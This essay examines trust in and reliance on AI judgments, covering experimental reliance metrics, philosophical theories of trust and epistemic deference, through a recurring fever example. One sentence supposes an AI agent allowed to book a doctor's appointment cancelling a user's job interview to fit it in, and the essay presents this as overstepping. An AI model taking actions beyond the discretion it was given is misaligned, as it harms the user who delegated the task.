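# Trusting AI judgments: what it means and when to give up control

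## What does it mean to let an AI system judge for you?

An AI judgment is an output of an AI system that answers a question or settles a choice, such as a diagnosis, a recommendation or an action the system takes for somebody. People now get these judgments from chatbots, tools built into their work, and agents, which are AI systems that can operate other software. Deciding how far to follow them is a new version of an old problem. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people take advice from one another, and engineers studied how operators work with automated machinery. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from those two fields.

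Adoption means accepting an AI judgment after seeing it, while delegation means letting a system decide or act without reviewing its output first. For example, a woman who has had a fever and aching joints for three days might ask a chatbot whether she needs a doctor. If she reads its advice to wait another day, weighs it against how she feels, and waits, she has adopted its judgment. If she copies the reply into her clinic's online form without reading it, or has an agent decide whether she needs an appointment and book one if so, she has delegated.

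When she adopts, she can look at the particular reply, notice that it doesn't account for her recent trip to the tropics, and reject it, but when she delegates, she has only her beliefs about the system and about the sort of question she is leaving to it.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both decisions in the same people. In their study, 23 experienced quiz players drafted teammates from a pool of 16 AI systems. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer alone, and a wrong early answer lost the team points. The humans' only control was to mute it beforehand. On other questions, the team saw its AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores before choosing a final answer. In one game, a clue began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI system buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer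 was Christ. Its teammates immediately asked to mute it. Muting only stopped a system from buzzing, so the team could still see its suggestions on the questions where they reviewed answers first. It is reasonable to want a system's advice without wanting it to answer for the team.

Someone who adopts an AI's reply has the chance to catch an error in it, but she may not check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering study in which people opened the sources linked to an AI answer only 22–28% of the time. Someone who skims the reply and follows it has adopted it, by the definition, but has checked it hardly more than someone who delegated.

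### Reliance and trust

Adoption and delegation are both forms of reliance, which means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whatever one feels about it. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can in principle see it. Trust is the attitude behind some reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, but experimenters have mostly worked with the rough division between attitude and behaviour.

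Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. The client might also trust the adviser in general but decide that this piece of advice is wrong. The woman with the fever could end up following a chatbot she doesn't trust if it is three in the morning, the clinic is shut and she has nobody else to ask.

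### How researchers measure reliance

Watching people use chatbots does not show whether they rely on them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users type next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If the woman reads the advice to wait, closes the window and waits, she may have been following the advice, or she may have been going to wait anyway. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what she thought before she read the reply.

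In the usual experiment, therefore, the participant sees a case and answers alone, then sees the AI system's advice and keeps or changes her answer. Psychologists developed this answer-advice-answer design to study human advisers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this design or a version with more steps. An experiment in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) is close to the fever example. It showed 46 lay people in the United Kingdom lists of symptoms and asked whether each imaginary patient had a cold, influenza or dengue. Each participant did this 120 times, choosing a disease, seeing a screening tool's diagnosis, and then having the chance to revise the choice.

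To score the answers, a researcher also needs a reference standard, the answer or rule that determines which outputs count as right. This was easy for von Felten and colleagues because they had generated the patients' symptoms from known diseases. When either the person or the system is right and the other is wrong, there are four possible outcomes. If the person was right at first, she can keep her answer or abandon it for the system's wrong advice. If she was wrong, she can correct herself by following the system's right advice or keep her answer.

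Here are some invented counts. A participant reads 200 descriptions of symptoms and answers "see a doctor" or "wait" for each. Her first answer matches the advice in 120 cases, and in those she never changes her mind. The other 80 cases come out like this:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right answer kept | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer abandoned | 6 |
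| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong answer corrected | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong answer kept | 20 |

Over-reliance is following an AI judgment that is wrong. She had 30 opportunities for it, the cases in which she began right and the advice was wrong, and she took 6 of them:

over-reliance rate = 6 / (24 + 6) = 20%

Under-reliance is rejecting an AI judgment that is right when one's own answer is wrong. She had 50 opportunities for that:

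under-reliance rate = 20 / (30 + 20) = 40%

Schemmer and colleagues, who set out this way of scoring, report the complements of these figures. Their "relative self-reliance" is the share of right answers kept, here 80%, and their "relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong answers corrected, here 60%. Appropriate reliance, which means following AI judgments when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, would put both at 100%. Both measures are needed because a participant could score 100% on the first by ignoring all advice, or on the second by following all of it.

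The rates depend heavily on the denominator, so comparing them across studies without checking it is misleading. Raees and Papangelis list one formula that divides the abandoned right answers by all initial disagreements. On the counts above, that gives 6 out of 80, or 7.5%, where the first calculation gave 20%. Using the same denominator lowers the under-reliance rate from 40% to 25%. The denominator matters in real data too. Gor and colleagues found that quiz teams who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. But usually at least one AI teammate had backed the team's answer, so the team had little reason to switch. In the 62 cases where neither AI teammate had backed it, the rate was 12.9%.

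There is a deeper complaint about scoring by outcomes, which is that it relies on hindsight. Suppose the woman knows that when she and the system disagree, the system is right nine times in ten. She follows it, sensibly, and this happens to be the tenth time. The table still counts her among those who abandoned a right answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition partly for this reason. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the advice given that it differs from her own answer:

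reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI advice | AI advice ≠ first answer)

For the invented participant this is (6 + 30) / 80, or 45%. On their account, she over-relies only if her level is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information and stakes. They also weight each error by how much it lowers the expected payoff, since it hardly matters whom one follows when both are about equally likely to be right. This seems a fairer way to judge a person, but it is more demanding than filling in the table, which requires only an answer key. The researcher must also specify the payoffs and work out what the rational decision-maker would have done. Most studies use the simpler sense of over-reliance, in which a high rate means many errors but not necessarily many foolish choices. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's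 own checking, is one of several explanations for such errors.

Answering before seeing the advice may also change the behaviour under study. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. When participants started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice without an explanation, they switched to it only about 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that committing to an answer had anchored people to it, and they cite evidence that working alone first reduces over-reliance. The woman with the fever, by contrast, asks the chatbot because she has no answer yet. The quiz players also had no first answer, or were unsure of it, in about half of all cases, and Gor and colleagues report that they then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. So the laboratory figures may well understate how readily people follow advice in ordinary use.

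A study that compares people's own answers with an AI's advice can't measure delegation, because a person who delegates sees no advice. Gor and colleagues instead had to estimate what each team would have scored if it had muted its AI teammates at other moments or not at all. By these estimates, eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, though teams picked the best moment only 9% of the time. The estimates involve some guesswork, because when an AI system buzzes early and gets the question wrong, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have got it right.

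### When the person and the system agree from the start

That leaves the 120 cases in which the participant's first answer matched the advice. Say that both were right in 100 of them and both wrong in 20. Suppose a participant first answered "wait", the system advised "wait", and her final answer was "wait". The experimenter cannot tell whether she relied on the advice or ignored it, because her answers would be the same either way. Von Felten and colleagues exclude such cases for this reason, and Guo and colleagues leave the reliance level undefined for them. Schemmer and colleagues add that if someone's final answer differs from both her first answer and the advice, it is doubtful whether this should be called reliance at all.

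About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed include these cases. They take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. The invented participant received wrong advice 50 times, 30 times when her first answer was right and 20 times when it was wrong, and her final answer was wrong in 26 of the 50. On this view, her over-reliance rate is 52%. Her behavior is the same as before, but the rate now includes 20 errors that she had made before the system offered any advice.

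Excluding cases of agreement also has a drawback. If a person and a system are each right nine times in ten on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases, and the four outcomes describe only the remaining 18%. Agreement can also affect what people do next. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work suggesting that agreeing with an AI system's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less. The woman who already meant to wait may stop taking her temperature after reading the reply. Experimenters can detect a little of this effect by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but confidence ratings don't show whether people act differently.

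### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. These ratings are related to how people use a system. When Warren and colleagues had 208 people judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts, those who reported more trust in the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who reported less tended to rely more on the underlying evidence. The kind of trust also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of persuasive chatbots, the questionnaire covered several dimensions of trust, but only trust in the system's competence predicted whether people went along with it.

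In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings mostly tracked behaviour across the experiments, but this exception is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rely on a system as much as they trust it.

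This is partly because people rate a system as a whole but decide whether to rely on it case by case, given the alternatives they have. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but used them heavily. They avoided human experts for fear of looking incompetent, even though they thought better of them. This is a small piece of evidence based on what students said about themselves, but the behaviour is familiar from people who search online for an embarrassing symptom before asking a doctor.

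Reliance can also change when trust does not. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words in each hotel review that had influenced the system's verdict, participants corrected 39% of their wrong answers, up from 30%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Their average trust rating barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40. Participants who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer, but also slightly more likely to abandon a right one.

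## Is trusting an AI system more than relying on it?

Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves reliance and something else. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the "extra factor". Some philosophers think it depends on the motives of the one being trusted. AI systems don't seem to have the right kind of motives, so on this view people can rely on them but can't trust them. Others think it depends on the person who trusts, who stops checking or questioning, or hands over a decision. On this view people can trust a chatbot, and perhaps also an ordinary object such as a rope.

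Being trustworthy means deserving trust, and people can trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her. Similarly, the trust ratings that experimenters collect show how users feel about a system, but not whether it deserves their trust or could deserve it at all.

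### Trust in someone's motives

The modern debate goes back to 1986, when Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it involves depending on their goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, since they had depended on his habits and not on any concern he had for them. As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, which means giving someone a chance to harm us and feeling confident that she won't take it. Goodwill is little help without ability, and in *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier includes a belief in the other person's competence.

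Others thought goodwill was the wrong requirement. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism. In 1996, Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, but she later emphasized responsiveness. A trustworthy person, she then argued, treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. Russell Hardin explained trust in terms of self-interest. On his account, I trust you when I think your interests "encapsulate" mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue. For Katherine Hawley, I trust you when I believe you have made a commitment and rely on you to keep it.

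When the woman with a fever asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor, it may begin by saying it is sorry she feels unwell, but that is poor evidence of goodwill. Hardin's account fits the company better than the chatbot, because the company wants her to come back, though that is not quite the same as wanting her to get well. Responsiveness is the hardest of the three to judge. If she types that she has nobody else to ask and will do whatever the chatbot recommends, the reply may well become more cautious. On Jones's account, however, her dependence has to be a reason for which the other party acts. A change in the output doesn't establish that, since a thermostat also responds to the cold without acting for a reason.

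In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) develops such doubts into a general argument that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them. He criticizes guidelines published in 2019 by a European Commission expert group, which promoted "trustworthy AI" and included the technology itself among the things people should trust. Ryan divides trust into five components: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of goodwill or obligation. AI systems can meet the first three. A passenger can be confident that a self-driving car will get her home, the car may be competent to do so, and she will suffer if it isn't. But Ryan holds that the car cannot betray her or act from goodwill or obligation. Some theorists think a well-founded prediction is enough for what they call "rational" trust, which Ryan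 classes as a form of reliance.

By that standard, much of the experimental research on trust in AI is not about trust. The definition that Schemmer and colleagues took from research on automation does not mention motives, and participants who give a system a high trust rating may only be reporting confidence. Ryan would not deny that people feel more than confidence. Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that they can have a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. He also thinks that people who treat a system as a moral partner may hold it responsible for mistakes and overlook those who built it or chose to use it.

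Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that on accounts like Ryan's, calling an AI system untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy, like giving a number a colour. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group, called the guiding idea of its guidelines "conceptual nonsense" because he thought only humans could be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

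The argument has two weak points. The first is the premise that AI systems lack the relevant motives. Ryan restricted his paper to narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks such as detecting insurance fraud, and set general AI aside as speculative. An agent that plans and carries out many kinds of work doesn't fit that description well, and Durán and Pozzi's survey includes several philosophers who attribute a minimal form of agency or intention to AI systems. But a system can pursue a goal with little agency and be indifferent to the person who set it, so minimal agency would not obviously give a chatbot goodwill.

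The other weak point is that classing rational trust as reliance is a matter of definition. Zanotti and colleagues observe that the dispute quickly becomes a clash of intuitions, because philosophers don't agree on which relationships count as trust. Philosophers therefore have no neutral set of examples for testing a definition.

### Trust as giving up control

Another driver once lost control on a country road and hit Nguyen head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers and believed in their goodwill as much as before, but he could no longer drive without being suspicious of them. He says he had lost his trust in them. If that description is right, trust requires more than relying on people and believing in their goodwill.

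Nguyen thinks he lost an unquestioning attitude. On his account, trusting something to do a job means being disposed to accept immediately that it will, and to deflect doubts about this. His main example is a climbing rope. A novice halfway up a wall already depends on the rope for her life, but she keeps testing it and telling herself it will hold. She relies on it but does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until falling bores them. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and can attend to the climb. Nguyen argues that people with limited attention have to treat many things this way, including their own memories.

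A user who trusts a chatbot in this sense reads "wait another day" much as she would read a note she had written herself. She may still read every word, so trusting is not the same as delegating. A person can also delegate without trusting, as when a quiz player leaves an AI teammate free to buzz but worries about it for the whole question.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues developed a related account for medical AI. As Zanotti and colleagues describe it, a physician starts by relying on a system while she learns how well it performs. Eventually she stops updating her beliefs about it and just uses it. She now has "simple" trust, which means she is willing to rely on the system without deliberately seeking or processing more information about what it can do. Her trust becomes "reflective" when she also believes that her simple trust is justified. A physician who stopped checking because several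 hundred comparisons had gone well could have both kinds of trust, while one who stopped because she got tired of it might have only simple trust.

People usually stop monitoring and questioning something at the same time, but they can stop one without the other. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher called Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible. She still acts on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is without questioning it, so by his definition she trusts her memory. But she never stops gathering information about what memory can do, so it is less clear that she has simple trust in it. Conversely, a physician might stop gathering evidence about a diagnostic tool but still feel uneasy every time she uses it.

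In Philip Nickel's account, which Durán and Pozzi call discretionary, a clinician trusts an AI system when she is disposed to give it the authority to settle a question that matters, because she expects that it will do this well and that it ought to, given its purpose. Baier had earlier noted that people we trust usually have some discretion over how to look after what we leave with them. Her example of exceeding that discretion is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. An AI agent that has permission to book a doctor's appointment makes a similar mistake if it cancels a job interview to make room for it.

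Suppose a hospital gives a doctor a tool that marks patients green, amber or red according to their risk of being readmitted. If she trusts it in Ferrario's sense, she has given up checking the colours against patients' later outcomes. In Nguyen's sense, she has given up attention, and no longer thinks to ask whether a red mark is right. In Nickel's sense, she has given up the right to decide who gets a follow-up visit, because the colour now determines it, though she might still audit the tool every month. Nickel adds that giving a system authority only because there is no better option isn't trust, so a woman who follows a chatbot at three in the morning only because the clinic is shut would not count as trusting it.

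These accounts conflict with Baier's over her own example. If Kant's neighbours stopped wondering whether he was on time, then by Nguyen's definition they trusted him, whatever he felt about them. Nguyen can accept this because he thinks there is more than one form of trust, and he offers his account as an addition to the older ones. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) breaks with them more sharply by rejecting the formula that trust is reliance plus something else. She treats trust as a basic stance that people take towards their senses, objects and surroundings before they can form justified beliefs. That may describe how we trust our eyes, but it seems a poor description of an adult trying out a new chatbot, who has plenty of beliefs with which to assess it.

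### Is trustworthy AI a sensible goal?

Critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" argue that building trustworthy AI is a bad goal on both kinds of account. If trust requires goodwill, or a relationship in which each side comes to trust the other, the goal is incoherent because AI systems lack the necessary social capacities. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, the goal is coherent but careless, because it amounts to encouraging people to ignore what AI systems do. The critics are especially concerned about systems that sort people into categories and can reinforce existing prejudices. They also reject a purely statistical reading, on which a trustworthy system is one that is right often enough to justify believing it, partly because error rates don't show whether a system makes strange errors that a competent human would not make.

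Nguyen can reply to the charge of carelessness in several ways. A good enough reason can overcome the unquestioning attitude he describes. The attitude is also limited to a particular function and, as Esi's case shows, allows general questions about reliability. Nguyen himself warns against a form of gullibility in which people build technologies into their lives too eagerly, without considering how these might change their attention or goals. Because he is describing what trust is, he can agree with the critics that much trust is unwise.

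The critics argue that at least the people who deploy or regulate AI have no right to stop questioning it. This is true, but it doesn't follow that everyone else must keep questioning it too. An inspector in a rope factory should keep thinking about whether the rope is safe, and her work is part of the reason climbers can stop. The critics accept that most people could ignore AI if it were well regulated, but they would call this trust in the regulators. That seems to misdescribe the climber, who has stopped thinking about the rope and may never have heard of the inspector.

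However, chatbots differ from ropes in ways that support the critics. A rope does one job, but a user may ask the same chatbot about a fever and a rental contract, and good answers about contracts are weak evidence that its answers about fevers are good. Nguyen himself points out that a service such as Google Search can change without its users knowing, whereas a manufacturer can't change a climber's rope after selling it. The unquestioning attitude therefore seems defensible for a narrow function that someone else keeps testing, but much less so for a general assistant.

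Zanotti and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for. The Commission's guidelines list seven requirements, of which technical robustness and safety is only one. Others include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues take this to suggest that the notion is meant to combine reliability with ethical features of a system's design and use. On this view, trust in people and trust in AI are different notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when somebody is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. The additional requirement for people is something like goodwill, while for AI systems it is features such as fairness and transparency, which don't depend on the system having any motives. Because human oversight is on the list, this kind of trust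 doesn't require people to stop monitoring the system.

Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. They are also opaque, and when a diagnosis is wrong it can be hard to say who is responsible. The problem with dark skin does not quite show that people want more than reliability, because a system that misses cancers in some patients is unreliable for those patients. It shows that average accuracy can mislead. Opacity and unclear responsibility are better evidence that people want more than reliability.

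Ryan could accept every item on the list and still ask why anyone should call the result trustworthiness. A lift also has to be reliable and accessible, its passengers are vulnerable, and its owner is accountable for it. Zanotti and colleagues concede that another word would be possible, but they prefer "trust" because of the common core. Their proposal works better as a standard for systems than as an account of what users do. It specifies what a hospital should demand before buying the software, but explains little about what changes in a doctor when she begins to trust it.

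### The people and institutions behind the system

Perhaps a person who says she trusts an AI system really trusts the people who designed and deployed it. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account and associate it with Margit Sutrop. Its advantage is that people can have goodwill, make commitments and take the blame. It also seems to extend to organisations, since Durán and Pozzi see no great difficulty in calling a body such as the World Health Organization trustworthy. The woman with the fever might trust the company to have tested its chatbot on medical questions, or trust her clinic not to link to a bad one.

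She has never met any of these people, but that needn't stop her from trusting them, since people trust whoever delivers their parcels without knowing who it is or even whether it is always the same person. A harder problem is that she can trust the makers without trusting the product. Nguyen gives the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope. The manufacturer's good intentions don't help her, because she needs to know how worn this particular rope is. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how their products work. Well-meaning developers can therefore release a bad diagnostic tool, and a user who knows that they mean well still knows little about how reliable its diagnoses are.

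It can also be hard to identify the people in question. Nguyen describes Google Search as a set of modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, and those modules use other modules. The same is probably true of a clinic's online form that sends patients' answers to another company's model.

Even when someone's attitude is directed at the company rather than the system, it may not be trust. Baier notes that customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoned food, and may also trust him to want them unharmed. Only the second is trust on her account. If the woman with the fever is counting on the company's fear of lawsuits, she is relying on it as those customers rely on the profit motive, and she may be right to do so.

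In Nickel's version of the proposal, the clinician's expectations are about the system, because she follows its output, but the people who designed and deployed it, and who invited her to use it, are obliged to meet them. This version seems the most useful because it fits the ordinary thought that one can trust a tool while doubting its manufacturer, and it doesn't make the tool answerable for anything.

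### Distrust

If only agents can be trusted, only agents can be distrusted. A patient with dark skin might read that a cancer-detection system performs badly on people like her and ask for a second opinion. On Ryan's account, she may have little confidence in the system, but strictly speaking she can't distrust it. He says that denying that AI can be trusted is no reason to distrust it, and that we can rely on things without trusting or distrusting them. His view is consistent, but it denies her the word "distrust", which she has a good use for.

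On Nguyen's account, she can keep it. He adopts Hawley's point that distrust is more than the absence of trust, and defines it as an actively questioning attitude. Between trust and distrust is what Hawley calls non-trust, in which a person has no settled tendency to question or not to question. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and neither trusts nor distrusts hiking paths. A person can also rely on something they distrust. Nguyen quotes a manual that tells trail runners not to trust wooden bridges. Runners may still have to cross them, and the advice is to slow down and hold on to something.

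Distrust is healthy when it responds to evidence that a system is likely to fail at the task in question. The patient's distrust is healthy by this standard. It is unhealthy to distrust a well-tested system out of prejudice against its makers, even if doing so happens to prevent an error. For a general chatbot, non-trust may be a better starting point than trust or distrust, since a user who questions every sentence will save little time by asking. A user can rely on the chatbot appropriately without trusting it at all.

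### Betrayed or disappointed?

Suppose the woman follows the chatbot's advice to wait, and the fever turns out to be dengue. Baier treats the possibility of betrayal, rather than just disappointment, as the mark of trust. On her account, the chatbot can disappoint the woman, as a thermometer might, but it cannot betray her. This distinction matters, according to Durán and Pozzi, because someone who has been betrayed can rightly demand an explanation or an apology, and it makes no sense to demand an apology from a lamp. A chatbot, unlike a lamp, will apologize on request, but if Ryan is right about its motives, the apology means very little.

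Nguyen thinks that objects can betray us, or at least do something very close to it. He quotes an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground. In his view, people feel this way when something they had made part of their own functioning stops working as part of it. A failing memory can therefore feel like treachery, while a collapsing shelf is only annoying. He doesn't claim that the ground has done anything morally wrong. His account would explain why the woman might be more shaken by a bad answer from an assistant she consults every day than by the same answer from an unfamiliar website. Nguyen also says that failures by the staff who make his laptop might leave him furious but not betrayed, because betrayal requires closeness. Similarly, the woman could feel betrayed by the chatbot and merely angry with the company, which is the reverse of what the reductive account would lead one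 to expect.

But she can only complain to the company, and whether her complaint is justified depends on what the company led her to expect. Baier suggests that for trust to be proper, the trusted party should have had a chance to accept it or to warn the other person off. A company accepts this trust when it advertises its chatbot as a source of medical advice and declines it when it blocks medical questions. Many cases will be less clear, such as when a company puts a warning under the text box but lets the chatbot answer as a family doctor would.

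## Can it be reasonable to defer to a judgment you cannot check?

Deferring to a source means believing or doing what it says because it says so, instead of relying on your own assessment. The woman with the fever can't tell from the reply "wait another day" whether it is right. But she has some reasons of her own to think this is more than flu, such as her aching joints and her recent trip to the tropics. Philosophers disagree about what people should do with such reasons when they hear from a source with better judgment. Some think the source's judgment should replace people's own reasons. Others think people should add it to their reasons and weigh everything together.

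### Replacing one's own reasons

Joseph Raz developed the replacement view for practical authority, such as that of the law, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief in 2012. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. She doesn't weigh the law against her hurry or count the possible fine as a further reason to stop. Zagzebski thinks an authority's beliefs work the same way. The fact that an authority believes something gives me a "preemptive" reason to believe it, which replaces my other reasons. I still have those reasons, just as the driver still knows she is late, but I no longer count them. In one of Zagzebski's formulations, I am justified in treating someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

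The main argument for this view is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version, in which someone makes up her own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's answer. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate when she ends up agreeing with it, but at her own higher rate when she still overrules it, so she would have done better to defer every time.

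Here is an invented example. A chatbot answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 70 correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those. If the user always defers, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she can expect this:

63 + (0.75 × 27) + (0.25 × 7) = 85

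The 63 are the questions that both answered correctly from the start. Her own opinions have cost her five right answers.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

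In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues for replacement in a different way. Suppose a pupil learns that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had the same experience and took it into account, so if she adds it to his judgment, she counts it twice and moves away from a view she knows is better informed than hers. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects. They still look red, but their look is no longer evidence of their colour.

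Grundmann acknowledges limits to the argument. An expert's judgment replaces a layperson's reasons only if those reasons belong to the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think that the expert lacks them. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that laypeople can usually assume that the expert has their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but he could not know whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

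The problem is often worse with a chatbot. A doctor will usually ask a feverish patient about recent travel, but a chatbot may have only what she typed. If the woman didn't mention her trip to the tropics, the chatbot's advice to wait doesn't replace the trip as a reason not to wait, even on Grundmann's view.

### When the source says something absurd

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony alongside our other evidence. Jurors do this when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. If an expert's testimony replaced the jurors' own reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

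She has two good replies to the argument from track records. First, someone who gives the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh her own reasons will score exactly as well as someone who discards those reasons. Second, someone who overrules the expert only when she knows the expert is wrong will do better than either. If the user in the invented example overrules the chatbot five times and is right in four of them, she gets 93 questions right, three more than the chatbot. Overruling the chatbot lowers her score only when the chatbot is right.

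On most questions, then, both views lead to the same belief. They differ when the source says something absurd. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. On Lackey's view, what the patient already knows about pills outweighs the doctor's word. On the replacement view, the doctor's word has replaced that knowledge, so it is unclear how she can object. Zagzebski says that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that she could only decide to do so by weighing the instruction against what she already knew.

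Grundmann also thinks Zagzebski's reply fails, but he defends replacement. On his version, the patient can't use her own medical opinions, but she can use reasons from outside medicine. For example, she would probably have heard if doctors prescribed such doses, so other doctors presumably disagree with this one. If she lives in an isolated community and knows nothing about what other doctors do, Grundmann accepts that it could be rational for her to believe the doctor, though he suggests the stakes might require a second opinion. On Lackey's view, she can reject the instruction at once, which is surely better advice.

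Grundmann's stronger point is that truths can sound absurd too. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her the chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises their chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Someone who weighs a mathematician's word against her own strong feeling that the odds are even may reject a proven result. Grundmann also cites research suggesting that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their competence in it, so their sense of what is absurd may be least reliable where they most need an expert. This is a reason to give one's own opinions little weight in unfamiliar fields, but not to ignore them entirely.

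An AI system's absurd-looking output may also be either a strange error or correct in a way the user can't yet see. One of Grundmann's examples is a calculator that displays "2+2=5". He suggests, among other things, that a calculator may be no better than we are at such easy sums, and so no authority on them. Similarly, a chatbot may be much better than the woman at telling dengue from flu, but no better than she is at noticing that it has read "three days" as "three weeks".

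### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities". He starts from Jäger's definition of an authority as someone a person correctly believes is able and willing to help her reach a goal, such as true belief, because the authority is in a substantially better position to reach it. By this definition, a chatbot might be an authority for the woman with the fever but not for a specialist in tropical medicine. The gap has to be large. Jäger says we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

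It is odd to describe a chatbot as "prepared" to help, for much the same reasons that it is odd to credit it with goodwill. Some theories of authority also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange rejects those theories because he thinks AI systems already play the part of authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy implies expertise and argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise at all. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, doubts that revising such concepts to fit AI does much to settle the important questions. For a user, at least, the label matters little. A sailor would be foolish to ignore a barometer because she liked the look of the sky, even though the barometer has no expertise.

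Lange doesn't recommend replacing one's reasons with an AI system's output. He worries that users will assume a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. If the system also shapes what they read, they may find it hard to notice that it has misled them. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own has none. He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. This fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which may hedge and give reasons at length, though those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

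His alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has relevant information that the system plausibly did not consider.

The trip to the tropics is an example of the last, and a nurse who tells the woman to come in at once might be an example of the third.

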